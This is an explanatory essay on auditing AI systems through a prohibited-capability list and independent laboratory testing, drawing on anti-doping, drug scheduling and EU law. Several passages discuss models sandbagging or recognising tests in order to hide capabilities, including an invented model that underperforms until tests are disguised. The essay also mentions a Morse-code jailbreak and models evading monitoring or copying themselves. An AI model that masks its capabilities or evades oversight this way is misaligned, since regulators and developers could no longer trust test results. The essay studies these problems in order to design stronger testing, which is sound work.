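# Auditing AI systems with a list of prohibited capabilities and independent testing

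## What a prohibited-capability list and independent testing are

A prohibited-capability list is an official, maintained list of things that an AI system must not be able to do, or may be able to do only under stated conditions. In independent testing, a laboratory that the developer neither owns nor controls tries to get the system to do the things on the list, which is how a regulator would find out whether it can. Sport has policed doping in roughly this way since 2004, when the first World Anti-Doping Code took effect. For AI, this approach is still mostly a proposal. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported that nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement in favour of independent evaluation.

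The main advantage of listing capabilities is that regulators can act earlier. They can test for a capability before anyone releases the system, whereas a ban on a use takes effect only after someone has misused the system or done harm with it, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. However, somebody has to define the capability precisely enough to test for it, and the test has to be hard to fool.

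### The four parts

The list is the first of four parts in a full regime. It names each capability and gives a threshold, the measured level at which the capability counts as prohibited. If an entry read only "dangerous hacking", a laboratory wouldn't know what to measure, and a developer could dispute whether the entry covered its system.

Independent laboratories do the measuring. A regulator accredits them, formally recognising them as competent and impartial, and can withdraw the recognition. Auditors usually distinguish first-party audits, which a company carries out on its own products, from second-party audits by a contractual partner such as a customer, and third-party audits by ostensibly independent outsiders. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, note that some people apply the third-party label even to a consultant whom the company hires and pays, so they also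 consider who selects and pays the auditor. Every audit system they surveyed, in finance, health, environmental protection and other fields, gave auditors some access to otherwise confidential material. Outsiders examining AI products had struggled to get such access.

Restrictions on capability-altering tools address changes made to a model after it is tested. Such a tool is any software, service or method that adds, restores or unlocks capabilities in an existing model. If anyone can buy one, the regulator can infer little from a passed test about what the same model will be able to do a few days later.

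The regime also needs a way to handle masking, which is anything that makes a test show less of a listed capability than the system has. The developer may mask a capability, for instance by submitting a weaker version of the system than the one it sells. The model may also mask one by deliberately underperforming on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. They call a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use evaluation awareness.

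### Basic terms

A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output, such as the language model behind a chatbot. A system is the model and everything around it, such as the chatbot's web search, filters and user accounts. The difference affects what to send to the laboratory. Schwab and colleagues observe that a model acquires its capabilities in training and that every system built on it inherits them, so one test of the model checks capabilities that all those systems share. But a system can also do things that the model alone cannot. For example, a model that writes attack code cannot itself attack a distant network until someone connects it to the internet.

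Weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run the model and change it. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and use it on their own machine. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on old radiology reports so that it drafts new ones better.

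A capability is anything a competent person can get a system to do. A model that writes working malware for an expert who words the request well has that capability, even if ordinary users see only refusals. A propensity is what a system tends to do unprompted or in ordinary use. For example, an AI agent told to fix one bug may start reading unrelated files. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats the two as separate measurements because the likelihood of harm depends on both. The list covers capabilities, but propensities also matter to the audit because a system's tendency to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests, can mask a capability.

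Safeguards are measures that stop users from reaching a capability the model has, such as a filter that blocks any answer containing a recipe for a nerve agent. Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to get a system's best performance, such as allowing it fifty attempts at a problem and a good code editor. *The Singapore Consensus* describes a case that shows why this effort matters. One system consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, and the flaw was discovered only after release. A tester who tried only plain English would probably have missed it.

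### One model from submission to decision

Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron and wants to sell it in a country that runs all four parts. Heron, the country and the numbers are invented.

The list in force that month includes breaking into defended computer networks without human help. The threshold is success on 5 of 20 simulated company networks. A system above the threshold may go only to security firms that the regulator has vetted. The company hands over Heron's weights, a description of its safeguards and the results of its own tests, in which Heron broke into none of the 20 networks. The regulator picks an accredited laboratory.

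The testers first run Heron as the company intends to sell it. It refuses nearly every task and scores 0, which matches the company's figure. When they switch off the safeguards, the score rises to 3. With better hacking software and more attempts per network, it reaches 4, one short of the threshold. But it bothers the testers that Heron handles each step of an intrusion well, then fails when the steps are combined in an obvious test. They rebuild the simulated networks to look like a customer's routine maintenance job, and Heron breaks into 9.

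The laboratory reports all the scores and its suspicion of sandbagging, and leaves the decision to the regulator. Under this country's list, the regulator must go by what the model can do without its safeguards, because safeguards can fail and someone with the weights can strip them out. The company will say that it sells Heron with its safeguards on, which makes it harmless in this respect, but Heron can still go only to vetted security firms, and the company must keep the weights private. The company can ask for a second test at another laboratory. The regulator records a digital fingerprint of the weights so that inspectors can check later that the Heron in use is the one the laboratory tested.

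Six months later, a start-up advertises a fine-tuning service that removes safeguards from commercial models. The tool restrictions require the start-up to have a licence to sell the service, and any Heron customer who uses it must send the altered model back for testing. If the weights had leaked by then, neither rule would help much.

### Anti-doping as the closest precedent

Anti-doping has a counterpart to each of the four parts under a single set of rules, the World Anti-Doping Code, written by the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA). *The International Legal Framework for Fighting Doping in Sport* (Pavot, 2025) traces WADA's creation in 1999 to the Festina scandal at the 1998 Tour de France. WADA is a private foundation under Swiss law, headquartered in Montreal, and governments and the sports movement share its control and funding equally. Governments also give it authority through a 2005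 UNESCO convention, which now has 192 member states and commits them to carry out the Code at home.

The *World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) to publish its Prohibited List at least once a year. A substance can be listed if it meets two of three criteria (it can enhance performance, it can harm health, and its use violates the spirit of sport), or if it can mask the use of another prohibited substance. An athlete with a medical need can apply for a therapeutic use exemption.

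National anti-doping organisations, international federations and major event organisers run the tests, and they can require a sample from any athlete under their authority at any time and place. To avoid a conflict of interest, some federations delegate testing to the International Testing Agency, founded in 2018. The samples go to one of about 30 WADA-accredited laboratories. The anti-doping organisation in charge of the case chooses the laboratory, and the athlete has no say. Only a laboratory that WADA has accredited or otherwise approved can establish the violation of having a banned substance in a sample. The athlete can require analysis of a second "B" sample before the finding stands.

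Laboratories do not impose penalties; as a rule, the organisation that ordered the sample also brings the case under its own procedures, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne hears appeals. The athlete's intent does not affect whether a violation occurred, and for most substances any reported quantity in the sample is enough. The Code also applies to the people around the athlete. Trafficking in a banned substance and tampering with the test are violations, and possession can be one for a coach or a doctor as well as for the athlete. WADA monitors whether sports bodies comply, but the Court of Arbitration for Sport decides cases of non-compliance, so the agency that writes the rules does not judge the bodies that apply them.

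The anti-doping system has many critics. Pavot reports complaints that liability without fault is disproportionate, that the duty to disclose one's whereabouts invades privacy, and that WADA's governance lacks transparency. The UNESCO convention does not penalize states that neglect it. An AI regulator that copied this structure would probably face similar disputes.

Four other testing systems offer narrower comparisons:

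- In vehicle emissions control, a regulator approves a type of car on the strength of a standard test and then has to worry about how the same car behaves on the road.
- Gambling regulators rely on laboratories to examine a machine's software before a casino may install it, and on later checks that nobody has swapped the software.
- Drug laws sort substances into lists called schedules and let doctors and researchers handle, under licence, what everyone else may not.
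- The Chemical Weapons Convention combines schedules of toxic chemicals and their ingredients with international inspection of factories, many of which make ordinary products.

### What exists for AI in late 2026

Testing is the most developed part. The UK's AI Security Institute and outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research test leading models before release, but only if the developers agree. Developers also test their own models, but *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a 2025 proposal for a reporting standard, found no widely used standard for documenting the results. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them but does not require an outside tester. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions as of 30 July 2026, excluding the United States and China. They found evaluation bodies in eleven, of which only the European AI Office can act on its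 findings. Tam, in *United States*, describes the American federal approach as largely voluntary, with bills on mandatory audits and pre-release evaluation not yet law. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the state laws of California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, although California has now legislated for standards and a registry of evaluators, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. The list is much less developed than testing, as none of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues counted sets a capability threshold. ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed requiring a licence for changes to a model after approval. None of these regimes combines all four parts.

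### How testing a model differs from testing an athlete or a car

A model can be copied and changed after the test. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model into something the laboratory never saw, so a test result applies only to the version tested. ControlAI's licence would cover developers who build on an approved model, with automatic approval if the change brings no significant gain in capability. That assumes someone can recognise a significant gain without repeating the whole test, and it doesn't address people who download published weights and modify the model without telling the regulator. Copying also helps the regulator, because a laboratory can keep an exact copy and run a better test on it years later, much as anti-doping organisations store samples to reanalyse.

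Most dangerous capabilities also have legitimate uses. Sport loses little by banning anabolic steroids, since few athletes need them and those who do can seek an exemption. But the ability to find software flaws is as useful to a company repairing them as to an intruder exploiting them, and *The Singapore Consensus* also counts chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge as dual-use. Lawmakers have mostly responded by regulating what people do with AI. Of the 127 prohibitions in the survey by Schwab and colleagues, 90 concern a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the bans on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. Regulating uses spares legitimate users but gives up most of the chance to act before harm occurs. Conditional entries on a list, like the one for Heron, recover some of that chance but require the regulator to vet users as well.

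Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. Volkswagen's cars detected official emissions tests because somebody wrote software to do so, but a model may learn to tell a test from real work without anyone intending it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists the lack of evaluation methods that hold up against increasingly test-aware models as one of the obstacles to checking capabilities. If a laboratory gets a model to do something on the list, that shows the model can do it. Failing to do so is weaker evidence that the model can't, because it may have held back or the testers may have missed the right approach. *The Singapore Consensus* concluded in 2025 that current tests could not rule out a given harmful capability. As long as that remains true, the amount of freedom granted after a pass should depend on how hard the laboratory looked.

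## Writing the list of prohibited capabilities

For each entry, the drafter has to decide what kind of thing to prohibit, why to prohibit it, what measured level triggers the prohibition, and what happens to a system that reaches that level. Governments, scientists and AI developers have written lists that settle some of these points, but mostly for purposes other than independent testing, so a drafter can borrow only parts of them.

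### What to list

Someone worried about hacking by AI could prohibit a capability (the model can break into a defended network), a propensity (the model tends to probe networks without being asked), an output (the model writes working attack code) or a use (a person breaks into a network with the model's help). The choice affects which systems are prohibited and what work a laboratory has to do.

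Article 5 of the EU AI Act, the best-known set of binding AI prohibitions, is mostly about uses. Among other things, it bans using AI to manipulate people in harmful ways, to rate them on their social behaviour or to recognise their emotions at work or school, though many of the bans have exceptions (Smuha, 2025, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*). A laboratory can't enforce bans on uses before release, because no test of emotion-recognition software will show whether the buyer plans to install it in an office. The Act also excludes research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service (European Union, 2024, *EU AI Act*). A capability list meant to catch dangerous models early would have to apply before then.

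Outputs are easier to test. China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, combines a list of risks with a bank of test questions. A tester asks the questions, reads the answers and counts the bad ones. This shows how the service behaves for customers with its safeguards in place, which is what a content regulator wants to know. It's a poor guide to what the model could do for somebody who gets past the safeguards. The method also works poorly for hacking, because an intrusion consists largely of commands that a network administrator might type on an ordinary day.

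The IDAIS-Beijing statement, which Chinese and Western scientists signed in 2024, covers both capabilities and propensities. Under its red lines, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help, which concerns a capability, and no system should act to increase its own power unduly, which concerns a propensity. The two need different evidence, because a single success shows that a model has a capability, while a propensity is a rate that may be low. Suppose a model does something prohibited in one of every 10,000 ordinary jobs. A laboratory that watches 1,000 jobs has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but if customers give the model a million jobs a day, the prohibited behavior will occur about a hundred times a day. An entry for a propensity therefore needs a maximum rate and a description of the work in which to measure it. Confirming a very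 low rate could take more runs than a laboratory can carry out.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI can sign to show how they meet the Act, specifies four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It then lists possible sources of risk, including 14 capabilities and 10 propensities. Neither list would work as a set of prohibitions without redrafting. "Loss of control" means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and a laboratory would have to break that into things it can test, such as whether the model can copy itself to another computer. The 14 capabilities include using tools and processing images and sound, so a ban on them would cover most commercial models. The Global Call for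 AI Red Lines left the drafting of prohibitions to governments.

Most entries on a list that laboratories are to enforce should probably name capabilities rather than uses, because testers then don't have to guess who the customers will be. Ordinary laws could still ban uses, since police and courts can deal with the user.

### Criteria for entry

Sport has a simple rule for deciding what goes on a prohibited list. WADA considers any substance that meets two of its three criteria (performance, health and the spirit of sport), then decides at its sole discretion whether to list it. But if WADA finds scientific evidence that a substance could mask the use of another, it must list that substance, whether or not it meets two of the criteria.

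The nearest AI equivalent comes from a company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions for the capabilities that the company tracks most closely, and a capability has to meet all of them:

- There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability, or something that closely tracks it.
- The harm is severe, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.
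- The harm is "net new", meaning that the same people could not have caused it at the same scale or cost with existing tools, such as those available in 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* is looser. Under it, a risk must be specific to the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Other features, such as how quickly the harm occurs and whether a few people could cause it, only contribute to the judgement.

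A capability should have to meet the criteria of both severity and novelty to be on the list. A rule requiring any two of severity, novelty and irreversibility would not carry over well, because it would include capabilities that don't belong there. For example, explaining how to start a forest fire is severe and irreversible, but anyone with matches can already start one. Permanently spoiling an online word game by solving every puzzle is novel and irreversible, but too minor for regulators to be concerned with. Irreversibility is more useful later, when the drafter chooses between a ban and a condition, because a society can allow more systems if it can undo the harm they cause.

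Measurability differs from the other criteria because it concerns the state of testing rather than the danger. If the drafter requires it, the list will omit grave capabilities that nobody can test for yet, but without it, laboratories will receive entries they can't test for. OpenAI keeps a second list of "research categories" for this reason, which includes a model's ability to survive and replicate on its own. The company studies these capabilities and develops tests for them without attaching the full set of thresholds. A regulator could do the same with a provisional part of its list.

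An AI list would also need a separate ground for prohibiting masking. The IDAIS-Beijing statement has something close to this in its requirement that no system be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other red lines. The Athletics Integrity Unit's *Understand the Prohibited List* places diuretics alongside masking agents in a class banned at all times, and a healthy athlete can do without them. But evaluation awareness may be much harder to remove from an AI system, since a model that reasons well about its situation in general will probably sometimes detect that it is being tested. Prohibiting evaluation awareness outright could rule out most of the strongest models. It might be better to interpret the other test results more harshly when a model shows it. OpenAI plans to respond to sandbagging by finding a way of testing that overcomes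 it or, failing that, by assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model could do.

WADA's third criterion, the spirit of sport, is a value judgement. Much of Article 5 of the EU AI Act is also based on values, including the ban on emotion recognition at work. Values are a sound reason to ban a use, but a laboratory cannot measure them, so they are a poor basis for a list of prohibited capabilities.

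Anti-doping rules let WADA prohibit a substance only in combination with another, if the performance benefit appears only when an athlete takes both. The drafter can do the same with AI capabilities. OpenAI warns that a model could get around the company's own monitoring if it combined hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. An entry could prohibit this combination without prohibiting either capability alone.

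The other feature is finality. WADA's decision to list a substance can't be challenged, so an athlete can't defend a case by arguing that the substance doesn't enhance performance. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could dispute its test result but not the science behind the entry. However, a mistaken entry would then bind everyone until the regulator corrected it. An AI entry can keep a whole product off the market, so courts may not allow the regulator as much discretion as WADA has. The regulator would be safer if it published the criteria each entry meets and the evidence that it meets them.

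### The threshold

A threshold has four components: a reference task, a human baseline, the number of attempts the model gets, and whether its safeguards are on. The developers' own thresholds are the most detailed in use, but they still consist mostly of task descriptions.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, gives the wording of CB-1. Anthropic (2026) revised CB-2 in version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 26 May 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* summarises the change. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, in each of its tracked categories.

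| Threshold | Who does the work | What the model must make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining, and deploying, known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic CB-2 | The model, in place of world-leading specialists | Developing novel chemical or biological weapons from start to finish |
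| OpenAI biological and chemical, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI biological and chemical, Critical | An expert, or the model alone with laboratory equipment | For the expert, a highly dangerous new threat; for the model alone, the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or new biological threat |
| OpenAI cybersecurity, High | The model | Automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws |
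| OpenAI cybersecurity, Critical | The model, with tools | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or inventing and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |

None of the six specifies a score, a number of tasks or a number of attempts. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of OpenAI's policy, says that the document hardly discusses the tests and describes the cyber thresholds as worrying. A company that applies its own policy can fill such gaps with judgement, but two laboratories working for a regulator would fill them differently, and a developer would want the more lenient one.

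Even careful wording can have two meanings. One of Anthropic's thresholds for AI research referred to compressing two years of progress into one. After publication, readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the first meaning. The choice matters because researchers could get twice as much done while a shortage of computing power kept overall progress slow.

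The change to CB-2 is harder to classify. According to ConductAtlas, the old wording concerned a model's ability to help moderately resourced teams backed by experts, while the new wording requires that the model be able to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification. But a model could greatly help a competent team without being able to replace the best specialist in the field, and such a model seems less likely to cross the new threshold than the old one. A regulator that made the same edit to a public list would be changing the law, so it should publish examples on each side of the threshold.

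The human baseline can be a person who does the task without the model, which shows how much the model helps, or a professional whose performance the model has to match. Either baseline needs a fixed date. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and help with AI research against its own researchers in 2024. If the comparison were with whatever tools people have today, each new model would look only slightly more helpful than the last, and models could gradually reach a prohibited level of capability without any one of them crossing the threshold. However, testers will find it harder each year to recruit volunteers who still work as people did in 2021.

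The number of attempts a model gets can matter as much as the task. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. A 5% chance per attempt becomes 40% over ten attempts and 92% over fifty. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in 2024, it disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts, although it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* sensibly suggests matching the effort that the relevant wrongdoers could make. Somebody attacking websites can try thousands of times at little cost, while somebody culturing a pathogen may get only a few tries before running out of money or attracting attention.

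The Code of Practice defines "model" to include versions with few or no safety measures, and it has signatories assess separately how well their safeguards withstand attack. A prohibited-capability list should also keep the measurement of capabilities separate from the measurement of safeguards. If the threshold applied only with safeguards on, a very dangerous model with a good filter would not be listed, and the regulator would have no reason to ask how it was guarded or who could copy its weights. If the model is tested without safeguards, it goes on the list, and the regulator can then decide what the developer may do with it based on the quality of its safeguards.

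A drafter may also want a warning level below the threshold, because models improve between tests, but the size of the margin between the two is hard to justify. Anthropic's early policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" in its evaluations. The 2024 review found that existing techniques could not make confident predictions about such a buffer, and the company relied on observation and rough estimates instead.

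### Banned, conditional or notifiable

The anti-doping list bans some substances at all times and others only in competition or only in particular sports. A separate monitoring programme covers substances that WADA wants to watch but has not banned. Laboratories report when they find one, and WADA publishes anonymous totals by sport, but the athlete has not committed a violation. The Athletics Integrity Unit lists caffeine and nicotine among the substances monitored in 2026.

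An AI list could use three grades. Nobody may release a system with a *banned* capability, and the regulator may require the developer to stop work on the model or destroy it. A *conditional* capability is lawful if the developer keeps to stated terms, such as tested safeguards, secure storage of the weights or vetted customers. A developer whose model has a *notifiable* capability has to report it and repeat the test at intervals, but faces no other restriction.

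The IDAIS-Beijing red lines all belong to the banned grade, while OpenAI has versions of all three grades. At OpenAI's High level, a model needs safeguards before release and security controls during development. At its Critical level, a model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's research categories resemble a watch list. The distinction between High and Critical is useful for a drafter. High capabilities significantly increase existing dangers, while Critical ones create an unprecedented danger for which society has few defences ready.

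A conditional entry works only if somebody has written the conditions. OpenAI's 2025 text did not specify the safeguards for Critical, and instead required the company to halt further development until it had specified them. This gap began to matter in practice in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in its model Astra. If a public list had the same gap, the regulator would have to negotiate the conditions with a developer that had already paid for training and wanted to start selling.

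### Are these capabilities too general and too useful to prohibit?

The main objection to a capability list is that the same ability is often both dangerous and valuable, as with finding software flaws. OpenAI describes all three of its tracked categories this way. Legislators have accepted some of this reasoning. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) introduces bans on sexual imagery but expressly leaves providers free to develop the capability to generate images and video.

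The objection concerns the generality of these capabilities as well as their usefulness. A model that reads code well enough to repair a hospital's records system may well be able to attack it, and it need not contain a separate hacking component that an engineer could remove. If so, the only reliable way to comply with a ban might be to build a model that is worse at programming.

Defenders of a list answer that most entries need not be outright bans. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes its approach as if-then commitments, under which stricter safeguards apply if a model exceeds a certain level of capability. Sport similarly prohibits the misuse of some treatments while allowing their ordinary medical uses. The Athletics Integrity Unit explains that the 2026 list prohibits carbon monoxide except for diagnosis, and drawing blood except for tests or for donation at an accredited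 centre. The list also allows the asthma drug salmeterol up to 200 micrograms a day.

This reply seems largely right for models that a developer runs on its own computers. The developer can give a security firm access to hacking abilities that it withholds from the public, and withdraw the access if the firm misuses it. But a student or a volunteer who maintains free software may need the same help and have no hope of passing the vetting. That is a reason to make the vetting quick and cheap rather than to leave the capability off the list.

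The reply is much weaker for published weights, because anyone who downloads the model can strip out its safeguards and the developer has no customer list to vet. A conditional entry therefore amounts to a ban on publishing the weights of any model above the threshold. Some regulators will accept that for biological weapons. The decision is harder for hacking, because defenders also benefit from a free model they can run on their own machines.

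Conditions don't solve the problem of overly general entries either. If an entry reads "advanced programming ability", nearly every leading model will need a licence, and the regulator will spend its time on paperwork for harmless products. The regulator can avoid this by writing the entry around a complete harmful task instead of the skills that go into it. OpenAI's cyber thresholds do this in part by referring to end-to-end operations. But the narrower entry doesn't cover a model that can do nine of the ten steps of an attack, even though a skilled criminal could do the tenth.

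Even this approach may not work for some capabilities. AI research is probably the hardest case, because it draws on almost everything a model can do and the harmless version of the task looks like the dangerous one. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's AI research threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Such an entry may have to be listed as notifiable until someone devises a better test.

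### Turning a vague phrase into an entry

The invented country that tested Heron had an entry for breaking into defended networks, with a threshold of 5 in 20. Its drafters might have started with the phrase "autonomous attack on a computer network", which is about as precise as most published red lines. A laboratory can't use that phrase, because it could cover a program that scans a network for open connections, which security staff do every day, or it could cover only the work of an intelligence agency. The figures below are also invented.

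The drafters begin with the result. IDAIS-Beijing's version of this red line refers to attacks that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm, but a simulated attack causes no financial loss. So they choose "gains administrator control of the network's central server", which a tester can check in a minute. This excludes harmless scanning and writing fraudulent emails. It also excludes attacks that flood a website with traffic until it fails, because the attacker never gets inside. If the regulator wants to cover those attacks, it needs another entry.

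The next term to define is "autonomous", which here means that the tester gives the model a goal and no further help. This definition excludes a model that only speeds up a human intruder. Such a model may be dangerous enough to deserve its own entry, with a different kind of test. The definition also creates a loophole, because a developer could train its model to stop every few minutes and ask whether to go on, then argue that it never acts alone. The tester may therefore answer "continue" as often as necessary, but may say nothing else.

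The drafters have to define "defended", since OpenAI's phrase "reasonably hardened" isn't specific enough. They require each simulated network to have every security update older than 30 days, which stops models that can only replay old, published attacks. They also require an alarm system that ends the attempt if it detects the intruder, which stops models that rely on guessing thousands of passwords. A model that fails against these defences wouldn't be prohibited, but it could still ruin a small clinic running ten-year-old software, and there are many such clinics. Lowering the standard of defence would make the entry cover many mediocre models, so the drafters instead make success against poorly defended networks notifiable.

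The drafters still need evidence that the networks are neither trivial nor impossible to break into. If nobody could break into them, every model would pass, so the drafters require that two penetration testers, professionals whom companies hire to attack their systems, can enter each network within five working days. A drafter worried about stronger attackers could choose a tougher baseline. The *Code of Practice for GPAI*, for example, describes hostile non-state groups as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to a million euros for one operation. Testing models on networks that take such a group months to enter would flag fewer models, and flag them later.

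The drafters also have to decide how many attempts the model gets. Suppose it has a 5% chance of breaking into any given network on each try. With one try per network, it will enter about 1 of the 20 on average, well under the threshold, but with ten tries at each it will enter about 8. The drafters allow ten. A real intruder who set off an alarm at one company might not get nine more chances there, but could move on to nine similar companies.

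The laboratory runs the test with safeguards off, so the prohibition covers Heron, which refused nearly everything in the form its maker intended to sell. Testers may fine-tune the model to stop it refusing, but they may not train it on hacking lessons, because that might create the capability they then report. The two kinds of training can be hard to separate, so the laboratory must keep the training examples for the regulator to inspect.

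With only 20 networks, chance can also put a model on the wrong side of the cut-off of 5. If the networks are equally hard and the outcomes independent, a model that can enter 30% of such networks in the long run will still score below 5 about 24% of the time, and one that can enter only 20% will reach 5 about 37% of the time. More networks would reduce both errors but cost more to build. As a compromise, the drafters have the laboratory run a second set of 20 whenever the first score falls between 3 and 6, and apply a cut-off of 10 to the combined 40.

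One gap remains. A developer could train its model to fail on simulated company networks and leave it able to attack a power station. Anti-doping has faced the same trick from chemists who alter a banned molecule slightly, and its list also covers substances with a similar chemical structure or biological effect to a listed one. The drafters add a clause of the same kind. The finished entry reads:

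> **Unaided intrusion into defended networks (conditional).** A model has this capability if, with its safeguards off and no human help beyond a stated goal, it gains administrator control of at least a quarter of the reference networks within ten attempts on each. Each reference network must have every security update older than 30 days installed and an alarm that ends any attempt it detects. Two professional penetration testers must also be able to break into each network within five working days. Comparable success against other defended systems also counts. The developer may supply the model only to vetted security firms and must keep its weights private.

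The sentence about comparable success brings back some of the vagueness that the other conditions removed. A developer will argue that a simulated power station is not comparable to a company network, and the regulator will need an expert panel or a published set of examples to answer. Without it, however, developers would only have to make their models fail on one kind of network to comply.

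## Revising the list as AI systems change

The intrusion entry would start to go out of date as soon as the regulator published it. A new model might learn to sabotage a water plant, which no entry covers. The simulated networks would stop resembling current ones, and better defences might make the entry unnecessary. The regulator therefore needs a procedure for adding, changing and removing entries, including a quick one for emergencies. Anti-doping, US drug law, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the EU AI Act all have such procedures, and the dates of recent changes show how long they take.

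### How existing lists change

Anti-doping has the most regular timetable. Under its Code, WADA must send proposed changes to sports bodies and governments for comment, and a new list normally takes effect three months after publication. WADA's Executive Committee decides on the changes each September, on the advice of experts. It approved the 2026 list on 11 September 2025 (WADA, 2025). The list was published on 24 September and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *The 2026 Prohibited List* (2025), a guide from UKAD, Britain's anti-doping organisation. Athletes could use the time in between to check their medicines and apply for exemptions.

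A new form of doping can go unbanned for much longer than three months. Repeatedly inhaling small amounts of carbon monoxide may stimulate the body to make red blood cells. During the 2024 Tour de France, a cycling website reported that three teams might be using the gas (TASS, *Без угарного газа и пиявок. Вступил в силу новый запрещенный список WADA*, 2026). The report evidently came too late for the list approved in September 2024. Cycling's governing body banned the practice outside medical facilities in February 2025, and WADA's ban took effect on 1 January 2026, about 18 months after the report.

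WADA sometimes deliberately waits before deciding whether to ban a drug. It has monitored semaglutide, the weight-loss drug sold as Ozempic, since 2024. Al Bayan's *أدوية إنقاص الوزن خارج قائمة حظر المنشطات في 2027* (2026) reports that such drugs will stay on the monitoring list in 2027 while researchers study whether they help highly trained athletes. A ban decided in September 2027 would apply from January 2028.

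US drug law has a faster route. The Controlled Substances Act allows the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to put a drug temporarily into Schedule I, the strictest class, to avoid "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DEA publishes a notice and can issue the order 30 days later. It has to consider how people are abusing the drug and the risk to public health, but it doesn't need the full scientific review required for a permanent listing. The order lasts two years and can be extended by one year while the permanent procedure is under way. In February 2018, the DEA used this power on a whole family of chemicals related to fentanyl. Congress extended that temporary listing repeatedly, for more than seven years in total, before making it permanent in July 2025.

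The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, but its members did not change its schedules of listed chemicals until 2019. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. That October, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding agents of this type to the schedules, and Russia later made its own proposal. The member states adopted both on 27 November 2019, and the new entries took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack. The delay did less harm than it might have because the convention already banned any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not a schedule named it. Listing the agents added duties to declare them and accept inspections. An AI list would lack this protection unless lawmakers also wrote a general prohibition.

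The EU AI Act requires a yearly review of its prohibited practices, but only new legislation can change them. The first review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), appeared on 20 May 2026. A new prohibition was justified only if the practice undermined EU values or fundamental rights, was not already on the list, and was not fully covered by other EU law. The Commission examined 547 consultation responses and 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025. It found that the Act did not prohibit systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent. One member state also suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware, which comes close to prohibiting a capability. The Commission thought existing laws probably covered the danger and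 left the idea for further monitoring.

Parliament and the Council adopted bans on both kinds of sexual material on 8 July 2026, only seven weeks after the review, so they must already have been working on them. The bans were not in the Commission's original Omnibus proposal of November 2025. Around the turn of the year, users of the social network X had its chatbot Grok produce sexualised images of real women and children, causing a public outcry. The European Union attributes the bans to the "widespread use" of such systems rather than to any one scandal. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, about 11 months after the Grok scandal and 18 months after the last incidents in the Commission's study. The change might have taken longer if legislators had not been able to add the bans to a bill already before them.

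The last column of the table shows how much something that doubles every four months would grow during each delay.

| Change | Start of delay | Rule could apply or applied | Months | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
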